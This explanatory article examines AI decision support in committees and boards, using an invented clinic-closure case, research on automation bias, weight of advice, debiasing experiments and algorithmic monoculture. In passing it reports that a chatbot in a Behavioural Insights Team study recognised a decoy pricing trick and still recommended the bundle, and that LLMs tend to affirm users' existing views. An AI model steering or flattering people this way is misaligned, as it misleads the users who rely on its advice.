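# AI decision support in boards, policy drafting and research synthesis: automation bias and organisational disagreement

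## What AI decision support is, and what it means to reduce disagreement

AI decision support is the use of an artificial intelligence system to inform a decision that a person or group still formally makes. The system might forecast a cost, rank applicants, summarise documents or draft a ruling. Hospitals and airlines have used such tools for decades. The tools now reaching boards, ministries and research teams are mostly large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and write prose. Because LLMs accept and produce ordinary language, a board member can paste in a set of board papers and ask questions about them without anyone having to commission a special tool.

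At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for governments. The report describes the systems' performance as "jagged" because a model that answers expert-level science questions may still fail to recover from a basic error partway through a long task. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. Checking every answer would reduce this problem, but people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output, or to stop checking because of it, despite contrary evidence.

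Organisations give many decisions to groups because people see and want different things. AI can help a group resolve a disagreement, meaning that the members deal with whatever divided them. It can also hide a disagreement, so that members stop voicing a difference they still hold or never discover that they differ. Or it can entrench one, if private conversations with the AI give each member better arguments for the view they started with. Readers can't tell from the minutes alone whether a disagreement was resolved or hidden.

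### One committee, four points of entry

In an invented example, a regional health organisation runs a small rehabilitation clinic on a separate site. The building needs repairs, patient numbers have fallen, and a committee of five must decide whether to close the site. Its members are the chair, the finance director, the medical director, the head of estates (who looks after the buildings) and a staff representative. They have 300 pages of papers, consisting of a surveyor's report, attendance figures, a transport study and letters from patients.

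AI can enter the decision process when the papers are summarised. The chair's office uses an LLM to produce a four-page summary, and most members read only that. If the summary gives the surveyor's repair estimate of £2 million but omits his later note that he had found damage to the foundations, the members who read only the summary all lack the same fact. Nobody at the meeting is then likely to raise it.

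AI can enter a committee's decision through questions that members ask it privately. The night before a meeting, the finance director might ask a chatbot whether the case for closure is sound, while the staff representative asks another chatbot for the holes in it. Each gets a fluent answer, and neither sees the other's. This use is easy to miss from outside. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a study of Microsoft staff, cites research in which employees treat AI as a private assistant and do not always tell the people who receive their work that they used it. It also cites a figure of 42% for daily use among employees in the US technology sector. Most committee members do not work in technology, so this figure is a poor guide to how many of them do the same.

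An LLM can also take part in the group discussion by listing the points covered so far, prompting a member who has gone quiet, or arguing the unpopular side. Members can also bring its output into the discussion themselves. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes a member who relays AI output to the group from one who discloses only selected parts of it, and both from systems that reword a member's message or run the exchange directly. If the finance director reads out a chatbot's paragraph in favour of closure but withholds the two paragraphs of doubts, the group is discussing AI output without knowing what was left out.

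Finally, after the committee votes three to two for closure, the secretary asks an LLM to write up the decision and its reasons. The medical director's support depended on a replacement bus service. The LLM could plausibly write "closure once a bus service is running" or "closure, with attention to transport", but the medical director voted only for the first. If the members approve the text quickly by email, the draft may settle a point that the meeting left open.

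An error can pass through all of these. The summary omits the surveyor's note, so the finance director leaves it out of his private question, nobody raises it at the meeting, and the secretary has no reason to put it in the draft, even though no member decided to ignore it.

### Why the members disagree

A vote of three to two can mean several things, and what would count as a good resolution depends on which.

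The members may have different information. The staff representative knows that the bus company plans to withdraw the route that patients would need, and the head of estates has the surveyor's note. This kind of disagreement is resolved well when members share what they know, someone checks it, and people revise their views. If nothing else divided the committee, the disagreement should then disappear.

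They may have different values or interests. Suppose everyone accepts that closure would save £1 million a year and add forty minutes to the journeys of 300 patients. The medical director thinks the longer journeys outweigh the saving. The finance director thinks the saving justifies them, because the money would treat more people elsewhere. The staff representative speaks for colleagues who would lose their jobs. More information will not settle this. A good way to resolve it is to state the trade-off, look for a bargain (the bus service might be one), and otherwise vote and record the losing side's reasons. Some disagreement will remain, but that does not mean the process failed. An LLM might help find a bargain, but it might also suggest wording so vague that both directors sign it because each can read their own view into it.

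Or they may judge the same facts inconsistently. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this unwanted variation "noise"; for example, two doctors may give identical patients different diagnoses. According to *How noisy is your company*, in the business magazine strategy+business, the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was 10%. When two of the three audited an insurance company, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters settling identical claims.

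Sibony and Sunstein, in a summary of the book, divide noise into three parts. In the committee, level noise might be the head of estates always guessing high on repairs. Occasion noise might be the chair being more pessimistic at the end of a long day, and pattern noise might be the finance director being strict about every site except the sort he once managed himself. They suggest that several people judge independently and the group takes the average, or that each person scores the components of the question separately before reaching an overall view. Bargaining is the wrong remedy, because when a disagreement is pure noise there is nothing to bargain over.

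Inconsistency can also make allies look like opponents. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond, whose career Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, review, introduced an equation for analysing how people weigh evidence. In a simplified form for two judges it reads

r = G × R₁ × R₂

where r is the correlation between their judgements over many cases, G is how similar their policies are (how they weigh cost against travel time, say), and R₁ and R₂ are how consistently each applies his own policy. Give two members identical policies, so that G is 1, and let each be moderately consistent, at 0.7. Their judgements then correlate at only 0.49. They agree in principle and will spend a good many meetings arguing. The reverse happens too. The finance director may vote for closure to save money and the medical director because she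 thinks the building unsafe, and their agreement lasts until somebody offers to pay for the repairs.

These sources of disagreement overlap. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise reflects people's values, preferences and tastes, so a committee that averages it away may be overruling someone's values while believing it is correcting an error. *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (2023), a paper on formal methods for group choice, divides the sources differently, into lack of information, conflicting values or priorities, and misunderstanding caused by partial information. It also contrasts a facilitator who gets members to discuss why they differ with an analyst who combines their preferences into a result. The group can get that result without learning why its members differ.

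Votes are poor at revealing the cause of disagreement. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons between pairs of options cannot separate structural disagreement from noise. For example, the health organisation might ask 600 patients about closing the clinic, cutting its hours or leaving it alone. If 300 patients rank the options close, cut, leave and the other 300 rank them in reverse order, there are two opposed camps. If 100 patients hold each of the six possible orders, there are no camps. Every pair of options splits 300 to 300 in both cases, so telling them apart requires a question about all three options together.

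For numerical judgements, *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a workflow in which each person gives a range instead of a single rating. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity, and comparing people's answers shows disagreement separately. If all five members say that repairs will cost between £2 million and £6 million, they are all unsure but do not disagree, and they should pay for another survey. If two members confidently say about £2 million and three confidently say about £6 million, someone should ask what each has read. A member who simply tells a chatbot to find common ground skips this step.

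### Agreement, accuracy, satisfaction and visible dissent

Studies of AI in groups measure at least four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Agreement is how close the members' final views or votes are. Accuracy is whether the choice or estimate is right, where a right answer exists. Satisfaction is how the members feel about the process. Visible dissent is whether the people in the room, or a later reader of the record, can tell that someone disagreed and why.

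Agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the members all accept that the clinic should close if repairs would cost more than £3.5 million, and that the true cost is £4 million. Working alone from the full papers, they estimate £2, £3, £4, £5 and £6 million, so the committee votes three to two to close, which is correct by its own rule. Suppose instead that they read the AI summary, with its outdated figure of £2 million, and each moves nine-tenths of the way from their own estimate towards that figure. The estimates become £2.0, £2.1, £2.2, £2.3 and £2.4 million, and the committee wrongly votes five to nothing to keep the clinic open.

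The gap between the highest and lowest estimates has shrunk from £4 million to £0.4 million, but the average squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, has grown from 2 to 3.26 (in millions squared). Sibony and Sunstein point out that shared error and scattered error count equally towards the total. Before the summary, all of this committee's error was scatter, and the high guesses cancelled the low ones. Now nearly all of it is shared, so the errors no longer cancel. If the summary had given the right figure, agreement would have risen just as much and accuracy would have improved, so the rise in agreement doesn't show whether the summary was right.

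Experiments show that these outcomes can change separately. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. With an LLM prompting the discussion, the share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, but members' ratings of the discussion did not differ significantly. The main measure also combines agreement with accuracy, because a group in which two of the three members chose correctly counts as a failure. Unanimous votes of any kind became more common, so part of the gain may have come from a hesitant third member joining two who were already right. That would still be an improvement, but a different one from helping groups discover the answer. *Bringing Everyone to the Table*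 (2025), an earlier experiment with a similar task, found that groups with an LLM facilitator shared more information, though Córdova and colleagues note that accuracy did not reliably improve.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", made simulated company decisions. When an LLM posted its own counterarguments, satisfaction improved. When it also passed on the junior's objections as if they were its own, juniors took part more but felt less safe. The final decision still matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment could not test accuracy, but a reader who saw only the satisfaction scores could easily suppose that the junior's view had begun to count for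 more.

### What evidence from elsewhere can show

Few experiments on these questions take place inside real organisations. Boards rarely let researchers randomly choose half their meetings to use AI, and a decision such as a closure happens only once, so nobody can observe the result of the alternative. Much of the evidence therefore comes from studies of doctors judging cases, people recruited online and groups of citizens discussing public issues.

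Hammond had a strict view of when such results carry over. As Dhami and Mumpower explain, he held that researchers must justify generalising to a new task by the same logic they use to justify generalising to new people. Testing 400 participants instead of 40 does nothing to make the task more like a board's. (Hammond admitted that he had not always kept to this himself.)

By that standard, each kind of evidence covers part of the committee's problem. Studies of doctors can show whether trained people catch an AI's mistakes, because medical cases often have a known answer, but the clinic closure does not. Citizens' groups bring real differences of value, but their members usually don't have to carry out the decision together. The participants in Córdova and colleagues' experiment were strangers who met once, in a text chat, and all wanted the same outcome because they earned a bonus only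 if all three picked the best candidate. Removing conflicts of interest to isolate disagreement over information is good experimental practice, but it makes the group very different from a committee with a finance director and a staff representative. Lee and colleagues did include opposed aims and a hierarchy, using role-play among Korean participants with an average age of 26.6. The junior believed that the seniors would decide his bonus, though that is a smaller stake than a career.

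A randomised experiment can show that AI caused a change under the conditions tested. If the same effect then appears among doctors, online strangers and citizens, it probably does not depend on the particulars of any one setting, and directors are unlikely to be immune. The effect may differ in size among directors, though, and it may not last once colleagues have learned each other's habits with the tool. Lee and colleagues' system ran on GPT-4o and Córdova and colleagues' on GPT-5, both older than the models many offices now have. A finding about the quality of the AI's advice may therefore already be out of date, though a finding that juniors defer to seniors probably still holds.

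One exception to the shortage of workplace evidence is an experiment, cited by Córdova and colleagues, with professionals from a single company who were developing product ideas. Individuals working with AI performed about as well as teams, while teams with AI did not do significantly better than teams without it. The participants were doing something close to their real work, but developing a product idea involves settling much less disagreement than deciding to close a clinic.

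## Why people accept wrong AI advice, and what reduces it

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits long before people used chatbots to help make decisions. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and an error of commission when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite other evidence. The clinic committee would make an error of omission if nobody asked about the foundations because the AI summary left them out. It would make an error of commission if it accepted the summary's £2 million figure despite having the surveyor's later note.

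Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. She told these students that the gauges were always right but the monitor could be wrong. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

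Students who had the monitor still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, because it helped with the many events it got right. Its instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students' average guess was only 82%. Even so, they mostly followed its wrong instructions. A notice warning that AI can make mistakes would probably have told them nothing they didn't already believe.

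### Attention, and the problem of fluent text

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute these errors to where people direct their attention. Their review found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. When an aid is usually right, most checks find nothing, so checking feels wasteful and people attend to other tasks. This works well until the aid errs. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes and affects experts as well as novices. A director with 300 pages to read before a board meeting faces similar competing demands.

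People can also be wrong about whether they checked. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots in simulated flights with airline-style automated cockpits tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. Similarly, a director might sincerely say she compared a figure with the annex when she had only expected the two to match.

Experience makes people less likely to accept wrong AI advice, but experienced people still often accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was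 correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

LLMs may make matters worse because they write well. Clumsy or evasive prose in a human memo can show where the author didn't know enough, but an LLM can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so the reader loses a clue about where to look harder. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls this the "fluency trap". The worry is reasonable, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly. There is better evidence that people accept wrong advice because it is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. A pilot can check a gauge in a second, but a director could spend a week checking a paragraph about demand for rehabilitation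 in 2031 and still not know whether it was right.

### How far people should move towards advice

People also reject good advice. Researchers can measure both failures using the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects a clinic to lose 40 patients next year. An LLM forecasts a loss of 80, and she settles on 70. Her weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the forecast, and 1 that she adopted it. The clinic committee members who moved nine-tenths of the way towards the outdated repair figure had a weight of 0.9.

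Her weight of advice is 0.75 whether or not she was right to move so far. If the clinic then loses 80 patients, she has cut her error from 40 to 10. If it loses 45, she has increased her error from 5 to 25.

Over many forecasts there is a best weight. If the manager's errors and the model's errors are independent and neither leans high or low, she minimises her average squared error by giving the advice a weight of

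H² / (H² + A²)

where H is the typical size of her own errors and A is the typical size of the model's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the model's errors are half the size of hers, it is 0.8, and if they are twice the size, it is 0.2. A weight of 0.75 is therefore about right for a model much better than she is and far too high for one that is merely as good. The trouble is that, with a model as uneven as an LLM, she rarely knows A for the question in front of her.

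The older evidence suggests that people sometimes give AI advice too much weight and sometimes too little. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. When the AI alone was better than the people alone, the combination tended to be less accurate than the AI, as you would expect if people overruled good advice too often. Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of LLMs.

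A trial with doctors soon showed a similar gap for an LLM. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to an LLM alongside their usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the results for the 50 physicians. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who lacked access. Some physicians with access may have asked poor questions or hardly used the LLM, so the results don't show that they saw the right answer and rejected it.

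Researchers have since examined whether training closes that gap. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later GPT-4 trial found a modest improvement, and that other recent work suggests larger benefits when doctors also learn how LLMs work. Better use of good advice would be valuable, but a doctor who has learned to use the tool more might also make more mistakes by following its wrong advice.

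### Trained physicians with partly wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this risk with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical references, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

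The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also recorded whether each participant's leading diagnosis was right.

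| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors lowered reasoning scores only in the other three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. The physicians could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group did, so some of those assigned to wrong advice may never have read it.

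The trial is good evidence that even trained users who can ignore AI advice do worse when it is wrong than when it is right. It had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level. The 20 hours of training may have prevented some errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It is also unusual for a system to be wrong in half of all cases, though users have less reason to stay alert when errors are rare.

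Evidence from ordinary practice can be less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had chatbot support in their consultations from the notes of those who did not. This counts against the idea that the physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the result is weak evidence of how those physicians would have responded to a confident mistake.

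### Explanations can help or mislead

An obvious remedy is to explain each recommendation, so that users can see when it has a poor basis. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this with 200 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether twelve used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, saw a recommendation from an AI system (a conventional price classifier, not an LLM) and then made a final choice. The system was 98% accurate in ordinary testing, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it got half of these cars wrong. They randomly assigned 102 participants to see an explanation of how the car's features had affected each recommendation, and the other 98 to see only the recommendation.

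When a question has only two options, researchers can count how often people switch answers instead of calculating a weight of advice. Across the twelve cars, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.60 times on average, and from a right answer to a wrong one 0.995 times. They therefore averaged about 0.4 fewer correct answers after seeing the advice. The advice was right half the time, which makes it hard to benefit from on a yes-or-no question.

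The effect of the explanations is less clear. People who received them found the AI somewhat more transparent, and in the study's statistical model, transparency was directly linked to fewer harmful switches (−0.255). But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and assigned it more of the responsibility for the outcome, and both beliefs were linked to more harmful switches (+0.211 and +0.217). The three paths add up to +0.173, a net link to more harmful switches. On this account, an explanation helps people catch errors but also persuades them that a competent AI has already checked the advice.

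Random assignment supports only part of that account, because the researchers randomised the explanations but measured trust and responsibility in a survey after the task. People who had just followed the AI several times might have reported trusting it because they had followed it. The correlation between receiving an explanation and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance with 200 people. The experiment gives a plausible reason why explanations could backfire, but it doesn't show that these did.

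Radiologists did benefit from explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. When the LLM set out its reasoning step by step, they were 7.2% more accurate than when it gave only a diagnosis, and 9.7% more accurate than when it gave a list of possible diagnoses. A radiologist can check each step against the scan and her own knowledge, whereas an online participant who learns that the mileage lowered the estimate by some amount cannot tell whether it should have. The studies may therefore differ because the radiologists could check the explanations and the online participants could not, which would fit the earlier finding on verification. For the clinic committee, "the surveyor's report gives £2 million on page 14" is a more useful explanation than a paragraph about balancing financial sustainability with patient needs, because somebody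 can check page 14.

### Whether LLMs reduce people's own biases

People make many mistakes without AI, and an LLM can point out some of them. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group answered alone, a second could consult a chatbot running on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and a third had to message it before answering. A fourth group also had to message the chatbot, but it had instructions to ask reflective questions and withhold answers.

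The compulsory chatbot that gave answers reduced three biases:

- **Sunk costs.** Participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard of a better room that was free. Without AI, having already paid £300 instead of £30 raised the share who kept the hotel by 29 percentage points. With the chatbot, the difference was 16 points.
- **Outcome bias.** Participants imagined driving a taxi along the route with the better record for punctuality. Without AI, an unlucky delay raised the share who would choose the worse route next time by 32 points. With the chatbot, it raised it by 10.
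- **Anchoring.** Participants saw a random number, either 100 or 50,000, before guessing how many babies are born in the United States each day. Changing the number shifted the median guess by about 24,000 without AI and about 2,000 with it.

The chatbot worsened a fourth bias, the decoy effect. BIT offered participants a cheap online magazine subscription or an expensive print-and-online bundle, and also showed half of them a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the bundle. Adding the decoy reduced the share who chose the cheap option by about 20 percentage points more with the chatbot than without it. In BIT's testing, the chatbot could identify the decoy as a trick that pushes people towards the bundle, and then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice.

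These results look more like deference to a source that was usually right than better reasoning. In the births question, the chatbot could supply roughly the correct figure, 9,900, and a person who copied it would no longer be anchored. If the benefit had come from thinking harder, the reflective chatbot should have produced it too. It did not significantly reduce any of the three biases, although it did make people more consistent across two versions of a moral dilemma. People who had used AI also did not show smaller sunk-cost or decoy effects on later questions without it. The participants in Britain and America were probably deferring to AI much as the physicians in Pakistan did, but the advice they received was better.

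Uneven dropout is a serious problem with the data. In the group without AI, 94% finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to message the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those with the reflective one. The people who left differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

### Countermeasures

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** Matschak and colleagues recommend that users record their own judgement before an AI explanation can influence it. The record preserves evidence of disagreement and makes it possible to measure the weight of advice, which is how far users shift towards it. If the five committee members had written down their repair estimates before reading the AI summary, the chair could have seen everyone converge on its figure and might have asked what in the summary had changed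 their minds.

People who record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice still sometimes abandon it when it is right. Matschak and colleagues' participants all judged each car first, and they still gave up about one correct answer in twelve. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how many more they would otherwise have given up. Recording a judgement is also useful only if that judgement has some basis. A director who has read none of the board papers will record a guess, and probably ought to abandon it. Writing the judgement on paper is safer than typing it into the chatbot, because LLMs tend to affirm what the user already thinks.

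**Displaying confidence.** After their first trial, the Pakistani team tested a warning system. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Unlike in the 2025 trial, both groups received the errors. Only one group received nudges, which are design features that steer people without restricting their choices.

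The nudges showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, so that physicians would expect some mistakes, and marked each recommendation with a confidence score and a traffic-light colour. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that level but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

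Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who received the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or large. Because the physicians saw both parts together, the trial cannot separate their effects.

The traffic light may also work less well in ordinary use, because the three models were checking errors that the researchers had planted, not ones that ChatGPT had made itself. Real mistakes often come from gaps that models share, and three models with the same gap could agree on a wrong answer and turn the light green. A board that builds such a system should test it on errors that its own model has made.

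**Training.** Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, probably because people can question a recommendation they see more easily than they can notice something missing. For the clinic committee, a course on evaluating AI output might help a member challenge a wrong repair figure, but would be less likely to help anyone notice that the foundations were missing from the summary. A list of topics that every closure paper must cover, written before anyone runs the summary, would at least give members something to check it against.

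The same study found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss unannounced problems and to follow wrong instructions. Having several committee members read the same AI output may therefore not be enough to catch its errors.

**Accountability.** Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whether or not the researchers had imposed it, did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A legal duty to oversee an AI system resembles imposed accountability, so its existence is weak evidence that anyone checks the system's output.

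Matschak and colleagues suggest telling users that the final decision remains theirs, and asking them to justify any change towards the AI's answer. Asking for a reason is probably more useful than the reminder, because "the model said so" would look weak in the minutes. However, a member could ask the model to write a better justification.

### When nobody can check the answer

All of these experiments relied on researchers knowing the correct answer. They could call a switch harmful because they knew the car's price, and they could plant an error because they knew the diagnosis. A board deciding whether to close a clinic has no known correct answer to check against, and its members may disagree about what a good outcome would be. A high weight of advice could then reflect good judgement or automation bias, and later events may never show which it was.

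Part of the decision can still be checked. Someone can get a second survey, telephone the bus company and recalculate the savings, and the experiments above are a fair guide to how people will handle AI advice on those points. The rest is a judgement about how much an extra forty minutes of travel matters. An LLM can give a confidence level for its recommendation on this, but researchers normally test confidence levels against correct answers. This judgement has no correct answer, so a traffic light showing the LLM's confidence can't be calibrated on clinic closures as it was on medical examinations.

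Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how far a recommendation holds up when the question changes. Their method, for choices between two options, has four stages, which the health organisation could apply to a recommendation to close the clinic:

1. Ask the same question several times. If the answer changes, the recommendation has no support.
2. Change the presentation without changing the decision, for example by listing "keep open" before "close". A reversal here also means no support.
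3. Add reasonable details that make the case more specific, such as the withdrawal of the bus route. If some of these reverse the answer, the support is conditional.
4. Move to a broader or related case, such as other small clinics in the region. A recommendation that survives the third stage but fails here has basic support, and one that survives all four has strong support.

Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on 100 choices across 22 topics, and on another 40 for which experts had decided in advance how much support a recommendation should have. For five of six models, the ratings rose with the level of support the experts had assigned, a statistically significant trend. Independent people also agreed more with recommendations that had stronger ratings, and this result was statistically significant for six of seven models. The ratings contained information that was missing from the models'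 stated confidence.

Agreement among people is an imperfect test, though, because a popular recommendation can be wrong, and so can one that a model repeats under every rewording. The method is better at exposing weak advice than at confirming good advice. Its most useful result for a divided committee may be a recommendation that holds only under certain conditions. If the model recommends closure until someone adds that the bus route will disappear, the members have found a fact the choice depends on, and the staff representative already knows whether it is true. If the model recommends closure under every variation, the medical director can still reject the advice, because it may weigh patients' time against money in a way she does not accept.

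## Shared errors and narrower views when one model advises many people

When the clinic committee's members estimated the repair cost separately, their high and low guesses cancelled out. After they had all read the same AI summary, they mostly made the same error, so it could not cancel out. This can happen wherever many people consult one LLM.

Suppose a board of nine is deciding whether to close the clinic, and each member separately estimates the repair cost. The more they make the same mistakes, the less they gain by averaging their estimates.

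For equally accurate judges, a formula gives the size of the gain. Let σ² be the variance of each member's error, which is roughly the square of its typical size, and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. A correlation of 0 means that one member's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. If n members average their estimates, the variance of the average's error is

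σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The formula above follows from the variance of the sum of the n errors, which consists of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ². The average is this sum divided by n, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by n².

If ρ is 0, averaging nine members' judgements cuts the variance to σ²/9. If ρ is 0.5, it cuts the variance only to 5σ²/9, so the nine carry as much information as 1.8 independent members. Adding more members barely helps, since at that correlation even a thousand carry slightly less information than two independent ones.

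The formula covers only errors that vary in direction from one decision to the next. A shared bias pushes errors in the same direction every time, as can happen when an AI tool routinely leaves late corrections out of its summaries. Averaging removes none of this bias, and the average squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

A shared adviser can still be a net gain if it is accurate enough. Suppose nine board members with independent errors adopt the same model, and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.5. The board's average improves only if each member's error variance falls below a fifth of what it was. Halving each member's typical error cuts the variance only to a quarter, so the board's average would be slightly worse even though every member had become a much better judge. Cutting the typical error by 60% would improve both the individual judgements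 and the average.

Board members' errors, though, are rarely independent even before they consult a model, because members read the same papers and often come from the same few professions. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.3, the model would need to cut each member's variance by only about a third to offset the correlation it adds. A board whose members think alike therefore has less to lose from a shared adviser than a more varied board does.

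### When the better algorithm gives worse results

Organisations also choose separately from the same pool, as when hospitals recruit from the same applicants or funders pick from the same research proposals. When many of them rely on one algorithm, this is called algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can make the organisations' choices worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

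In an invented example, two clinics each need a manager, and three people apply. Ana would be worth 10 points to either clinic, Ben 1 point and Carl nothing. Each clinic can rank them with its own panel or buy a ranking from an AI vendor. One time in five, a panel misses Ana's strengths and ranks them Ben, Carl, Ana. Otherwise it gets the order right. The vendor's algorithm makes that mistake only one time in ten, but it gives both clinics the same list. A coin toss decides which clinic picks first, and each hires the highest person on its list who is still available.

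If both clinics use panels, they lose Ana only when both panels overlook her, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). One of them always hires Ben, so their combined value averages 1 + 0.96 × 10 = 10.6 points, or 5.3 each. If both use the algorithm, they lose Ana whenever it overlooks her, which happens 10% of the time, and their combined value falls to an average of 10 points, or 5 each.

Neither clinic has a reason to go back to its panel, as the average value to one clinic shows:

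| This clinic uses | Other clinic uses its panel | Other clinic uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own panel | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| The algorithm | 5.85 | 5.00 |

Each clinic does better using the algorithm, whatever the other clinic does, so both adopt it and get 5.00, although they could have had 5.30. The algorithm helps whichever clinic picks first, because it is more likely to put Ana at the top. But when it ranks her too low, the other clinic misses her too because it uses the same list, whereas a separate panel would probably have noticed her.

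Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is more general. For any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings put different people at the top, the top person on either list must be better, on average, than the second person on that list. Second, an employer who picks later must do better when the previous employer used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better people to choose from.

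The condition about top names is useful within a single organisation. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a committee that wants to hire two people. If the condition holds, the committee should hire its favourite, then rank the remaining applicants afresh the next day. On average, this gives a better second hire than taking the runner-up from the original list.

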